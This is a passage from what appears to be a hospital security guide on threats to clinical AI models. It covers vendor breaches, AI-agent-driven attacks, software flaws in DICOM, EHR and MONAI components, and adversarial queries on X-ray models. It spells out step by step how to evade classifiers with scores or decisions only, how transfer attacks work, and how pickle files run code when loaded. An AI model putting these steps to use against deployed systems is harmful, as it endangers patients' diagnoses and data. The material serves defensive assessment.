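Change Healthcare was a vendor, and vendors account for many of the largest losses. US law calls a company that handles patient data for a hospital or insurer a business associate. In October 2025, four breaches at business associates affected 10.5 million people, while 20 breaches at healthcare providers affected about 472,000, according to HEAL Security. One month is a small sample, but the pattern continued in 2026. Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026) found that business associates filed only 11% of breach reports in the first half of the year but had two of the four largest breaches. The largest breach in TechTarget's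 (2026) list, which runs to June, affected 3,433,965 people at TriZetto Provider Solutions, a billing-services company. Paubox's *more than 19m affected by healthcare data breaches in 2026 so far* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which healthcare breaches involving third parties rose 60% in a year.

The vendor of the example hospital's note assistant is in much the same position as TriZetto. It receives notes from many hospitals, so an intruder can get more by breaking into the vendor than by breaking into any single customer.

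### What AI changes about the attackers

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that directs AI agents to search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Its developers built it for red teaming, in which an organisation tests its defences by having them attacked. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run.

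The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The evidence of a rise is therefore recent, and the agency's account includes no figures for the size of the rise or for hospitals.

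According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed and scale. This makes the example hospital's forgotten test server a more urgent problem. Attackers might once have missed it for years, but an AI agent that tries every address on the network could find it in minutes.

A lack of skill is also becoming a poor reason to leave an attacker out of a threat model. The AI company Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well users organised the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk from low-risk users. A criminal who knows nothing about machine learning may soon be able to use an AI agent to run a published attack on a model, although none of the NCSC's findings suggest that criminals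 are doing this to hospitals yet.

### Have attackers gone after models?

Attackers have deceived machine-learning systems in other fields. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes two fraudsters who deceived a facial recognition system used for tax in China in 2018. They used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs into lifelike moving faces, then fed the result into the system through a modified phone, bypassing its camera. The false identities let their shell company issue fake tax invoices. The fraudsters could keep trying until something worked because the system did not limit attempts.

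This was cruder than most attacks in research papers. Many of those use gradients, which are calculations from a model's internals showing how each small change to an input would shift the output. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), by Apruzzese and colleagues, examined a system in use for detecting phishing web pages. Eykholt and colleagues report that the study found a small number of pages altered to evade the detector, none with signs of a published attack method. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who computed gradients.

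Later work mostly accepts that finding but disagrees about how reassuring it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker doesn't need gradients and can instead try random changes, keeping whichever works best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, still cites no evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical. Neither paper deals with healthcare, but the same reasoning applies there. An intruder who can alter films on their way to the triage server could replace a patient's film with an older, normal one without any mathematics, so the hospital has to protect films in transit whichever method it expects.

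Researchers also tend to assume that attackers have too much access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked who could access the training data, the model and its outputs, and compared the answers with the requirements of six well-studied attacks, including evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference. All six were possible in at least some organisations, but research papers often assumed that attackers could alter more training data, or send more queries, than these organisations allowed. Companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, or let them do neither. The respondents came from many industries and were recruited through social media, personal contacts and online AI communities, so the results do not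 show what hospitals allow.

Eykholt and colleagues found the same problem in a published attack on a hospital system that detects staff opening records they have no reason to see. In the attack, a doctor or nurse hides one improper look at a record among other requests chosen to mislead the model. The attacker knows the model's internals and much of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that knowing 30% of one week's log means knowing about 24,700 requests, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe only 140 requests in that week. That estimate is probably too low, since one visit can involve several requests and staff also see what colleagues do. Even at ten times that number, the attacker would know less than 2% of the log. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but could probably bypass the monitoring.

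None of the healthcare incident counts or the studies by Chang, Grosse or Eykholt and their colleagues describe a confirmed malicious evasion or extraction attack on a clinical model. A systematic search might still find some.

### What health workers think attackers can do

Because so little is on record, the December 2026 version of Chang and colleagues' review includes a survey of 106 US health workers. Respondents rated how feasible it would be for each type of attacker to gain certain capabilities, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). The table gives the average ratings.

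| Attacker | Alter training data | Reach the model's internals | Alter the model's inputs | Obtain its results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 4.93 |
| Healthcare practitioner | 4.78 | 3.25 | 4.58 | 5.65 |
| Cloud provider | 4.92 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.75 |
| Healthcare organisation, such as an insurer | 4.16 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 5.02 |
| Healthcare researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.34 | 5.13 |
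| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.44 |
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 | 4.94 | 5.18 | 5.32 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that defenders should pay more attention to people and companies that already have access. The advice is sensible, but the ratings support it only weakly. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a quarter were nurses, 12.3% were physicians, and one (0.9%) was an IT administrator. Few of the other respondents are likely to know where their hospital keeps a model file or who can open it.

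Some answers look wrong. Respondents rated cybercriminals as more able to reach a model's internals than the cloud provider, which normally hosts the model. They also rated practitioners as more able than researchers to alter training data, though researchers often assemble it. Respondents may have been rating how dangerous each attacker sounded. Patients scored only 2.40 for their ability to alter a model's inputs, yet any patient of the example hospital can send a portal message that the note assistant will read.

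The survey is more useful as a guide to what staff notice. It found that 64.2% of respondents had come across AI in health records and 47.2% in administrative work, while relatively few had seen it in imaging. The concern they chose most often was inaccurate results caused by poor data. Ward staff may not know the term "adversarial attacks", but a security team could learn something by asking them when a summary last contained a mistake.

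Research papers focus on different attacks from those in the incident record. Chang and colleagues found far more papers on evasion than on availability, yet ransomware, the attack hospitals report most to the FBI, works largely by making systems unavailable. A gang that encrypts the triage server also stops the model running on it, even if they don't know the model is there.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

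Someone who alters an X-ray has every reason to stay quiet, unlike a ransomware gang, which has to announce itself to get paid. For anyone else to hear of the attack, a radiologist first has to notice that the model missed something, and staff then have to suspect tampering, although triage software misses some abnormal films even without an attacker. The hospital also needs a copy of the image exactly as the model received it, and someone has to make the case public. The US government's breach website would not list an attack on one patient's film because, according to Paubox, it lists only breaches that affect 500 or more people.

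Suppose there have been n attacks, and each independently has a probability p of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5, the chance that 20 attacks all stay hidden is about one in a million, so silence would be strong evidence that they had not happened. If p is 0.01, the chance is 82%. Someone who first thought 20 attacks and no attacks were equally likely should then lower the probability of 20 attacks only from 50% to 45%. Nobody knows p for clinical models, but it is probably much closer to 0.01 than to 0.5.

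This reasoning means only that a hospital can't use the lack of reported attacks as its main reason for accepting a risk. It doesn't suggest that attacks are common. The lack of reports is also better evidence about some attackers than others. Criminals who misled models to extort hospitals would have to make threats, and some victims would probably talk. A fraudster, or a state interested in one patient, would leave less to report.

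An absence of reported attacks would be more informative if hospitals looked for them. Eykholt and colleagues ran a query attack on a model that classifies small colour pictures. The attack needed 63 queries on average, many of them nearly identical. A detector that compared each new picture with the previous 50 caught the attacker in 76 of 100 trials, and in 87 of 100 when the model had been trained to resist attacks. The test involved a single user, and real hospital traffic would be harder to check. Still, if the triage server kept a record of recent films and nobody found runs of near-identical ones in it, the hospital would have some evidence that no one had been probing the model there, though the record could not reveal an attacker who was practising on a stolen copy.

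### The example hospital's choice

The example hospital plans for a ransomware gang with a stolen password and AI agents to search the network, an intruder at either of its two vendors, and a member of staff who misuses a valid login. For the note assistant, it also plans for anyone outside the hospital who can send in text, whether a patient or someone using a referring clinic's account. It includes the gang and the vendor intruder because of recorded incidents. It includes the outside writer, even without recorded incidents, because the route is open and takes almost no effort to try.

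For now, the hospital accepts the risk that a rival copies the triage model, because copying mainly harms the supplier. It also accepts the risk that a state alters one patient's film, because a radiologist reads every film the same day. The hospital writes down what would make it reconsider each decision. For example, if a prominent politician were admitted, the security team would check before the first X-ray who could alter films between the PACS and the triage server.

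## Finding software vulnerabilities

The example hospital plans for a ransomware gang that starts with one stolen password. To encrypt the PACS or the triage server, the gang also needs a software flaw or a careless setting that lets it use that password to reach those machines. Both of the hospital's machine-learning systems depend on several layers of software, and each layer tends to have different weaknesses.

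| Layer | Typical flaw | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and network | Missing updates, services left open | Control of the whole machine, including any model on it |
| PACS and DICOM software | No real check on who sends a film, crashes on malformed files | Films to read, replace or delete, or an outage |
| EHR interfaces | No check on whose record a user may see | Other patients' records |
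| Model-serving tools | Management pages without a login | The ability to query, replace or stop a model |
| Machine-learning libraries | Opening a file runs code hidden in it | Control of the program that opened the file |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys left where others can find them | Whatever the owner could do |

### Operating systems and web software

An intruder who controls the triage server's operating system can copy the model file, edit the threshold or switch the service off, without having to craft misleading inputs. The usual cause of such a break-in is an old system that no longer gets updates, such as the Windows 7 computer attached to the retinal camera that sends images to IDx-DR.

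This layer also includes the programming-language software that applications run on. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Wiz, reports flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in, whatever application the server hosts. Every PHP version from the past decade has at least one of them, and the PHP project released fixes on 21 October 2026. OpenEMR, a widely used open-source EHR, runs on PHP, so a clinic that had installed every OpenEMR update would still have been exposed until it also updated PHP.

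### Imaging software and malformed images

A machine that connects to a PACS identifies itself with a short name, its application entity title. If the PACS checks nothing else, any computer on the network that gives an approved name can send it images, and may also be able to search for and fetch other patients' images. This weakness comes from how hospitals set up DICOM, so software updates don't remove it.

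The programs that open DICOM files have more familiar flaws. One is CVE-2026-3650, in Grassroots DICOM (GDCM), a free library that other imaging software uses to read these files. (A CVE number is the public identifier for a known vulnerability.) The US cybersecurity agency CISA published advisory ICSMA-26-083-01 about the flaw in late March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *CISA ICS security advisories (AV26-297)* (2026) lists 3.2.2 as the affected version.

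A DICOM file begins with a short section about the file itself, in which each item has a two-letter code for its data type, such as date or text. When GDCM reads a non-standard code there, it can reserve a huge amount of memory and fail to release it. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-3650* (2026), one crafted file can fill the program's memory in a single read. The program then crashes or slows down everything else on the machine. If it restarts and takes the same file from the queue, it fails again, so the service could stay down until somebody removes the file.

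An attacker can exploit the vulnerability without logging in. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3650* lists a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity, so an attack could cause an outage but would not expose or alter data. For a triage system, an outage is the main harm to worry about.

A malformed file is more likely to arrive on a disc, through a web upload or from a shared folder than over the ordinary DICOM network protocol. Programs that send images over that protocol leave out the file's opening section, and the receiving program writes a new one. At the example hospital, the first computer to check is the one where staff import discs that patients bring from other hospitals.

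When CISA published its advisory, GDCM's maintainer had not responded to the agency's requests to work on the problem. Ubuntu, which distributes GDCM with its operating system, listed several releases as "Needs evaluation", meaning it had not yet determined whether they were affected. A hospital may therefore have the library even if no imaging supplier installed it, and it may be unclear who is responsible for fixing it.

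### Flaws in the interfaces to patient records

Software outside the EHR, including the note assistant, gets patient data through interfaces that should check each request, but these checks often fail. In the first quarter of 2026, the security company AISLE ran an AI analyser over OpenEMR's code and found 38 flaws that received CVE numbers, 24 of which involved missing or faulty authorisation. Typically, a user could supply the number of a patient, note or form, and OpenEMR would act on it without checking that the user had any right to that record.

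One of the flaws let a program that should have been limited to one patient see every patient's care team. FHIR is a standard way for health programs to exchange records. A program using OpenEMR's FHIR interface presents a token, a digital pass that may limit it to one patient. OpenEMR looked for a marker in the code to decide which parts of the interface needed that limit. The part that returns a patient's care team lacked the marker, so OpenEMR never applied the limit and produced no error. The code to filter by patient already existed, but nothing called it.

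If the example hospital's EHR had a similar flaw in the part that returns notes, an intruder at the assistant's vendor could use a pass for one patient to collect every patient's notes. The hospital would see only ordinary requests made with a valid pass.

Two of the most serious flaws were SQL injections, in which a program copies a user's text into a database command. OpenEMR's patient interface let the caller choose how to sort results and inserted that choice into the command unchecked. An attacker could enter database instructions in place of a column name and read data from other tables, including scrambled passwords. According to SecurityWeek, both injections required the attacker to be logged in. That requirement would not stop the gang in the hospital example, which starts with a login.

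Nine more flaws let text entered by one user run as code in another user's browser. Several of them let a patient plant code through the portal that ran on the staff side with a clinician's or administrator's permissions. The example hospital already treats portal messages as a way to reach the note assistant, and its team should also examine them as a way to attack the EHR.

### Why loading a saved model can run code

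Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, though most people think of model files as data. This flaw, called unsafe deserialisation, matters especially for machine learning because developers constantly save models, share them and load other people's.

1. A trained model exists in a computer's memory as a collection of linked objects. To save it, a program turns the objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Deserialisation rebuilds the objects from the bytes.
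2. Pickle, the standard format for this in the Python programming language, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. Most are harmless, such as "make a list" or "add this number". But Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so pickle also has an instruction to find a named function and call it with given values.
3. Ordinary loading does not restrict which function the file can name. An attacker can write a file that names one for running operating-system commands.
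4. Python follows the instructions in order as it loads the file. The attacker's command therefore runs before the program has looked at the result, and with all the permissions of the account that loaded it.
5. The rest of the file can hold a working model. Loading succeeds, the model gives sensible scores, and the user has no reason to suspect anything.

Loading a model file is safer if the program rejects any instruction outside a short approved list, or if the file uses a format that cannot call functions, such as JSON, a plain text format for data. Testing the model's accuracy first does not help, because the tester has to load the file to run the test.

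MONAI, an open-source toolkit that many developers use to build medical-imaging models, has had this flaw in several places. OSV's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that one MONAI script loads model files in the restricted way but other parts of the toolkit, including the code that loads checkpoints, do not. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Developers often download one and continue its training to save time and money, so a malicious checkpoint can easily reach their systems.

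An attacker can exploit CVE-2025-58757 without a model file. MONAI passes data between processing steps as sets of labelled entries, and it automatically unpickled any entry whose label had a certain ending. Anyone who could add an entry could therefore choose what MONAI unpickled. A flaw in the NumpyReader component extended the problem to files of numbers, which developers commonly use for preprocessed images. SecureLayer7's *MONAI NumpyReader Unsafe Deserialization via allow_pickle=True* explains that the project had already made other loading functions safe but had missed this one.

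A product containing MONAI is exposed only if an attacker can reach the flawed code. A triage product that reads only DICOM images and loads only the model its supplier installed may never call these functions on an outsider's file. The company that trained the model is probably in more danger, because its developers regularly open downloaded checkpoints and data.

### Which versions of MONAI have the flaws

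Two of the flaws in the table involve zip archives, not pickle. A file in an archive can have a name that points outside the destination folder. If the program unpacking the archive doesn't check for such names, it can overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

| Flaw | What sets it off | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-58755 | Unpacking a malicious archive | Up to 1.5.0 | 1.5.1 |
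| CVE-2025-58756 | Loading a malicious checkpoint | Up to 1.5.0 | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2025-58757 | Processing data with a specially labelled entry | Up to 1.5.0 | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-21851 | Downloading a malicious model bundle from a private catalogue | Up to 1.5.1 | 1.5.2 |
| Pickle flaw in `algo_from_pickle` | Loading a saved record of an automated training run | Up to 1.5.2 | 1.6.0 |
| Pickle flaw in NumpyReader | Opening a malicious file of numbers | Before 1.6.0 | 1.6.0 |

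When the three 2025 flaws became public that September, the notices stated that no fixed version existed. The description in OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) still stated this after an update in July 2026, although GitLab's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), last updated in September 2025, lists 1.5.1 as the fix. Someone who read only the OSV description would have thought there was no fix to install. A scanning program that compared version numbers would have correctly passed 1.5.1, because OSV's list of affected versions stops at 1.5.0.

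In 2026 the opposite mistake occurred when an advisory listed the `algo_from_pickle` flaw as fixed in MONAI 1.5.2, released on 29 January. Kodem's *Incomplete Fix in MONAI* showed from the project's history that nobody had changed the file containing the flaw since July 2024. According to SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)*, the advisory had mistakenly cited the repair of an archive flaw. A scanner using that advisory would have reported a vulnerable system as safe. In April the security company Snyk opened a separate entry, *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting monai package* (2026), with no CVE number or fixed version. A team that searched only by CVE number would have missed it.

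Version 1.6.0 switches off the functions that save and load these records as pickle files and offers JSON versions instead. An administrator can switch the old functions back on with a setting, so checking the version number isn't enough to rule out the danger.

### Model servers, exposed systems and leaked keys

Model-serving tools often began as software for researchers on a private network, so some have no login or leave it off by default. Without a login, anyone who can reach the server's model endpoint, the address where it accepts requests, can send queries. If the management page is also open, they can replace the model. When the tool also loads pickle files, replacing the model may be enough to take over the server. MLflow, a popular tool for storing and serving models, has a setting meant to block pickle files, but SecureLayer7 lists a flaw that bypasses it.

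The vendor's tools can also have ordinary flaws, and the hospital can't inspect those tools. The security company Varonis found a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google cloud service that companies use to build chatbots, and Google had fixed it by early July 2026. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that attackers could have hijacked conversations and tricked users into giving up sensitive information. If the tools from the note assistant's vendor had a similar flaw, the hospital would depend on the vendor to notice, repair and report it.

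All these weaknesses get worse when a system is open to the internet. Wiz runs a programme that uses AI to search for such systems in public services, hospitals and charities. Luttwak and Nagli (2026) report in *Scan for Good* that the programme had led organisations to fix hundreds of exposures by September 2026. That count covers many kinds of organisation and is not a rate, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a given hospital is to have an exposure. Two of the cases they describe were in hospitals. At a public hospital, missing access controls let anyone online take control of the mobile alert channel for the whole site. At a private hospital, an appointment-booking page accepted unsafe uploads, which an attacker could have used to take over a server and read clinical information and the signatures on consent forms.

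A hospital learns most from counting its own exposed systems. Its security team can look up the hospital's internet addresses in a search engine for connected devices, such as Shodan or Censys, and count the DICOM services and model endpoints it lists. The count should normally be zero, since clinicians who read films from home can connect through the hospital's remote-access system. Any exception needs a reason and a person responsible for it.

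An attacker with leaked credentials doesn't need a flaw in the software. Luttwak and Nagli found an administrator's key on the public web server of a national archive, and anyone who found it could read, change or delete 8.8 million files. They also found a cloud company's credential in the code of a public website. An attacker could have used that credential to publish malicious software. At the example hospital, the most valuable credentials are the triage supplier's login for remote repairs and the pass that lets the assistant's vendor fetch notes. Copies may be in scripts, old emails and the settings files of the test server that nobody switched off.

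### What AI has changed about finding flaws

The clearest evidence from health software is AISLE's work on OpenEMR, because anyone can look up the resulting CVEs. In its press release, AISLE (2026) called all 38 flaws critical, but its own list rates three as critical, 15 as high and 20 as medium. The company compares its 38 flaws with the 23 that a human team reported after a long audit in 2018. This comparison is weak because the two efforts examined versions of the code eight years apart, and AISLE sells the analyser it used. AISLE's findings made up more than half of the OpenEMR advisories in one quarter, but SecurityWeek notes that researchers regularly discover critical flaws in OpenEMR.

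OpenEMR repaired the flaws impressively quickly. AISLE reported its first batch in mid-January 2026, and OpenEMR fixed most of the flaws in version 8.0.0 on 11 February and the rest in three updates in March. AISLE's analyser drafted a repair for each flaw, and the maintainers used or adapted these drafts. OpenEMR now runs the analyser on new code before accepting it. But clinics still have to install the updates, and attackers can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was.

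Google's best-known example is harder to assess. On 30 September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model that Google recommends for cyber defence, among other uses. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports Google's claim that Argon, working in Wiz's programme, found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Google did not say whether a fix existed, and it named neither the software nor its maker. A hospital therefore can't check whether it uses the product and can only ask its suppliers whether Wiz or Google has contacted them.

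If Google's account is right, this year's AI tools may find flaws in software that last year's tools found clean. The PHP flaws also suggest this. They had been in the code for decades, and Tzadik and colleagues judge that proving attackers could exploit them was close to the limit of what human researchers could do. Attackers are getting better tools too, so a hospital should repeat its search whenever much stronger tools appear, not just once a year. Some hospitals may be able to use the strongest models early, since Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers healthcare providers access before general release.

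### Searching the example hospital

A security team can begin with a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product and each component's version. US law has required makers of new internet-capable medical devices to submit one to the FDA since 2023, so the triage supplier may already have one to share. The list has to include the components that other components depend on. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), 110 Python packages depend on MONAI, ten of them only through another package, so a product can contain MONAI even if its developers didn't choose it.

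Suppose the supplier's list for the triage server shows MONAI 1.5.2 and GDCM 3.2.2. The team looks both up in several vulnerability databases and asks the supplier whether the product uses the flawed functions. The supplier replies that it never calls MONAI's pickle functions but opens every film with GDCM. The MONAI upgrade can then wait for the next scheduled release, while the GDCM flaw needs a closer look. The list won't include weak passwords, open settings pages or mistakes in the supplier's own code, and it may omit libraries that came with the operating system.

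Next, the team scans the network. A vulnerability scanner connects to each address, identifies the software running there, and compares its version with a database of known flaws. In the example hospital, the scan finds the forgotten test server, which still accepts DICOM files and has missed two years of updates. It would probably not find MONAI, because a library inside an application doesn't respond on the network. A scanner with a login to each machine detects more, but neither kind finds unreported flaws. Scanners also raise false alarms, because Linux distributions such as Ubuntu often fix flaws in an old version without changing its main version number. Some older medical devices crash when scanned, so the team has to agree on scan times with the clinical engineers and leave out equipment in use on patients.

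Then someone reads the settings. At the example hospital, this configuration review turns up several problems that have no CVE number.

- The PACS accepts films from any computer that gives an approved name.
- Office computers can open the triage server's settings page.
- The triage software runs under an administrator's account, so a malicious file would give its author the whole server.
- The supplier's engineers share one password for remote repairs, and the connection is always open.

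A review of this kind describes the system on one day, and a hurried repair the following week can make its findings out of date. Reviewers also tend to check settings one at a time, so they can miss combinations like the view-only account and the open PACS.

Penetration testers look for those combinations by attacking the system with permission. The example hospital gives its testers what the ransomware gang would have, an ordinary staff login on an office computer, and asks them to change the triage threshold. They work on the old test server to avoid disrupting the live one during a busy shift. Before they start, the team deletes the test server's 2,000 real films, updates it to match the live server and disconnects it from the clinical network. The testers also send it a malformed film through a copy of the PACS, to learn whether the film's bad opening section arrives intact.

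Testers have a fixed number of days and a list of systems they may not touch, while an attacker may have months and will ignore the list. If the testers find no way in, the hospital knows only that these people did not find one in the time they had.

The note assistant runs on the vendor's computers, which the hospital is not allowed to scan or attack without the vendor's agreement. The hospital can ask for the vendor's software bill of materials and a summary of its latest penetration test. It can also test its own side of the connection, using invented patients in a test copy of the EHR. A tester uses an access token issued for one patient to request another patient's notes, then does the same for letters, results and every other type of record the interface offers. This test would have found OpenEMR's care-team flaw, even though other parts of the interface might have passed.

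## Assessing queries meant to produce a wrong result

The example hospital could repair every software flaw in its triage server and still get wrong scores for deliberately altered films. An attacker without a copy of the model has to find such alterations by trial and error, so whether the attack is practical depends largely on how many queries it takes.

### Searching with scores

To hide a collapsed lung on film x, the attacker looks for a small change d that brings the score s(x + d) below the threshold t. The search would be easy if the attacker knew the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of brightening each pixel. With scores alone, the attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel at a time, by brightening pixel i slightly, darkening it by the same amount, and comparing the two scores:

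gᵢ ≈ [s(x + heᵢ) − s(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is the size of the change, and eᵢ is an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. If h is 0.01 and the scores are 0.4003 and 0.3997, gᵢ is 0.03, so darkening that pixel should lower the score. This finite-difference estimate takes two queries per pixel. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, so one gradient takes 100,352 queries. The attacker may need a new gradient after every step.

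Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that a larger colour image would need 536,406 queries per gradient, and looked for ways to use fewer. Their attack updates a small batch of pixels at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient first. It also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 blocks, which it enlarges to fit the image, and uses more queries on pixels near the main object. Even with these shortcuts, the attack may need hundreds of thousands of queries, according to *FP-ZOO*.

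It is cheaper to change all the pixels at once. The attacker makes a pattern v of random values, adds a little of it to the film, subtracts the same amount, and compares the scores. This takes two queries however many pixels the film has. Averaging over q random patterns gives a rough gradient for 2q queries, or 100 queries if q is 50:

g ≈ (1/q) Σ vⱼ [s(x + hvⱼ) − s(x − hvⱼ)] / 2h

The estimate is noisy, but the attacker only needs a direction that lowers the score, even if another direction would lower it faster. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* reports that these attacks often succeed within tens of thousands of queries on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

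Some attacks don't use the gradient. They try a random change, keep it if the score falls, and otherwise try another. The Square Attack, for example, changes square patches of the image. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists its success rate as 99.8% on ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, a widely used image model, with an average of 401 queries and no pixel changed by more than 5% of its range. Small images take fewer queries. On 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photographs, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) measured an average of 147 queries for the Square Attack and 107 for a new method.

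*STROKE* (2026) compares attacks at limits of 5,000 and 10,000 queries. When it averages the number of queries used, it counts each failed attempt as having used the full limit. Averaging only the successful attempts would understate the queries an attacker should expect to use, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which films the attack will fail on.

### Searching with decisions only

An attacker who sees only whether the server flagged a film learns from small changes only close to the threshold, where a tiny change can switch the flag on or off. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built an attack on this fact. Against a flagged film it would work like this:

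1. The attacker starts from a film that the server doesn't flag, such as another patient's normal X-ray. They blend the two films and adjust the proportions until the blend only just escapes the flag. By halving the range each time, ten queries can fix the proportion to about one part in a thousand.
2. They make about 100 copies of the blend, add a different faint random pattern to each, and submit them all. The server flags some copies and not others. Comparing the patterns in the two groups shows which direction leads away from the flag.
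3. They move the blend in that direction, then mix in more of the original film until the result is back at the threshold. The blend now looks more like the original.
4. They repeat the process with more copies each round, until the remaining difference is too faint to notice.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested the attack on a ResNet-50 model, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median, across photographs, of the largest change to any pixel, converted to brightness levels out of 255.

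| Attacker's aim | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| One chosen wrong label | 84 | 56 | 23 |

Neither row reliably predicts how an attack on an X-ray model would go. A triage model has only two outcomes, so any wrong result is also the one the attacker wants, which makes the search easier. But ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many for similar things, and getting a model to mistake one dog breed for another may be easier than getting it to label a collapsed lung as normal.

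### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker can avoid most of these queries with a transfer attack. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, uses its internals to calculate the alteration, and sends the finished image to the real model, so the hospital's server might receive only one altered film. Models trained for the same task tend to rely on similar patterns, so an image that misleads one often misleads another.

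If the attacker can query the real model, they can train the substitute on its answers. In an early experiment by Papernot and colleagues, the target model misclassified more than 84% of the images prepared this way, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025).

A substitute model can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that an attack that uses only the target model's decisions usually needs 10,000 to 50,000 queries to reach a chosen label. Starting from a pattern made on a substitute cut one attack's average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports 93.71% success at reaching chosen labels on one ImageNet model with about two queries per image. Against DeiT-Base, which has a different kind of design,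 the same method had 64.05% success with about 60 queries.

A defender therefore can't rely on a low query count as a sign of safety if the attacker can get a good substitute model. Such a model may be easier to get in medical imaging than in most fields. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) observed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that nearly all of the most successful published models adapted one of a few standard designs first trained on ImageNet.

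### Experiments on medical images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested transfer on three medical tasks, with no queries to the target. They trained ResNet-50 models to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, and melanoma in photographs of skin. For each target they trained a separate substitute of the same design, and they limited the change to any pixel to 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On chest X-rays, the target's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1%. Using the same design for both models made the attack easier, since a real attacker may not know the design of a commercial product.

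Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, instead used queries to build a single pattern meant to mislead a pneumonia model on many X-rays. They built it from the model's scores for 200 chest X-rays, half of them normal. At each step, their program added or subtracted a smooth random pattern and kept the result if the scores for the original labels fell overall. The finished pattern was almost imperceptible. On 340 other X-rays, it changed about 40% of the labels for models with the Inception V3 design and about 50% for those with the ResNet50 or VGG16 design.

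The 50% figure reflects many false alarms but little missed disease, because half of the films were normal and the pattern made the models label most films as pneumonia. Koga and Takemoto also made patterns meant to make the models label every film as normal, and their effect varied widely by model. With VGG16, about 95% of films were labelled normal, which implies that the pattern hid roughly nine in ten cases of pneumonia. With Inception V3 the share was about 65%, or roughly three in ten cases hidden, and with ResNet50 the pattern worked no better than random noise. A hospital can't tell from these results how its own model would behave.

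Koga and Takemoto report the number of steps, not the number of queries. Each step scored all 200 films once or twice, so 5,000 steps would take one to two million queries. But the attacker can then add the resulting pattern to future films without querying again.

| Experiment | Access | Queries to the target | Limit on the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koga and Takemoto, pneumonia, any wrong label | Scores | Up to 2 million for one reusable pattern | 4% of an average image's magnitude | 40–50% of labels changed |
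| The same, aiming for "normal" | Scores | Up to 2 million | 4% | 95%, 65% or about 50% labelled normal, depending on the model (50% without an attack) |
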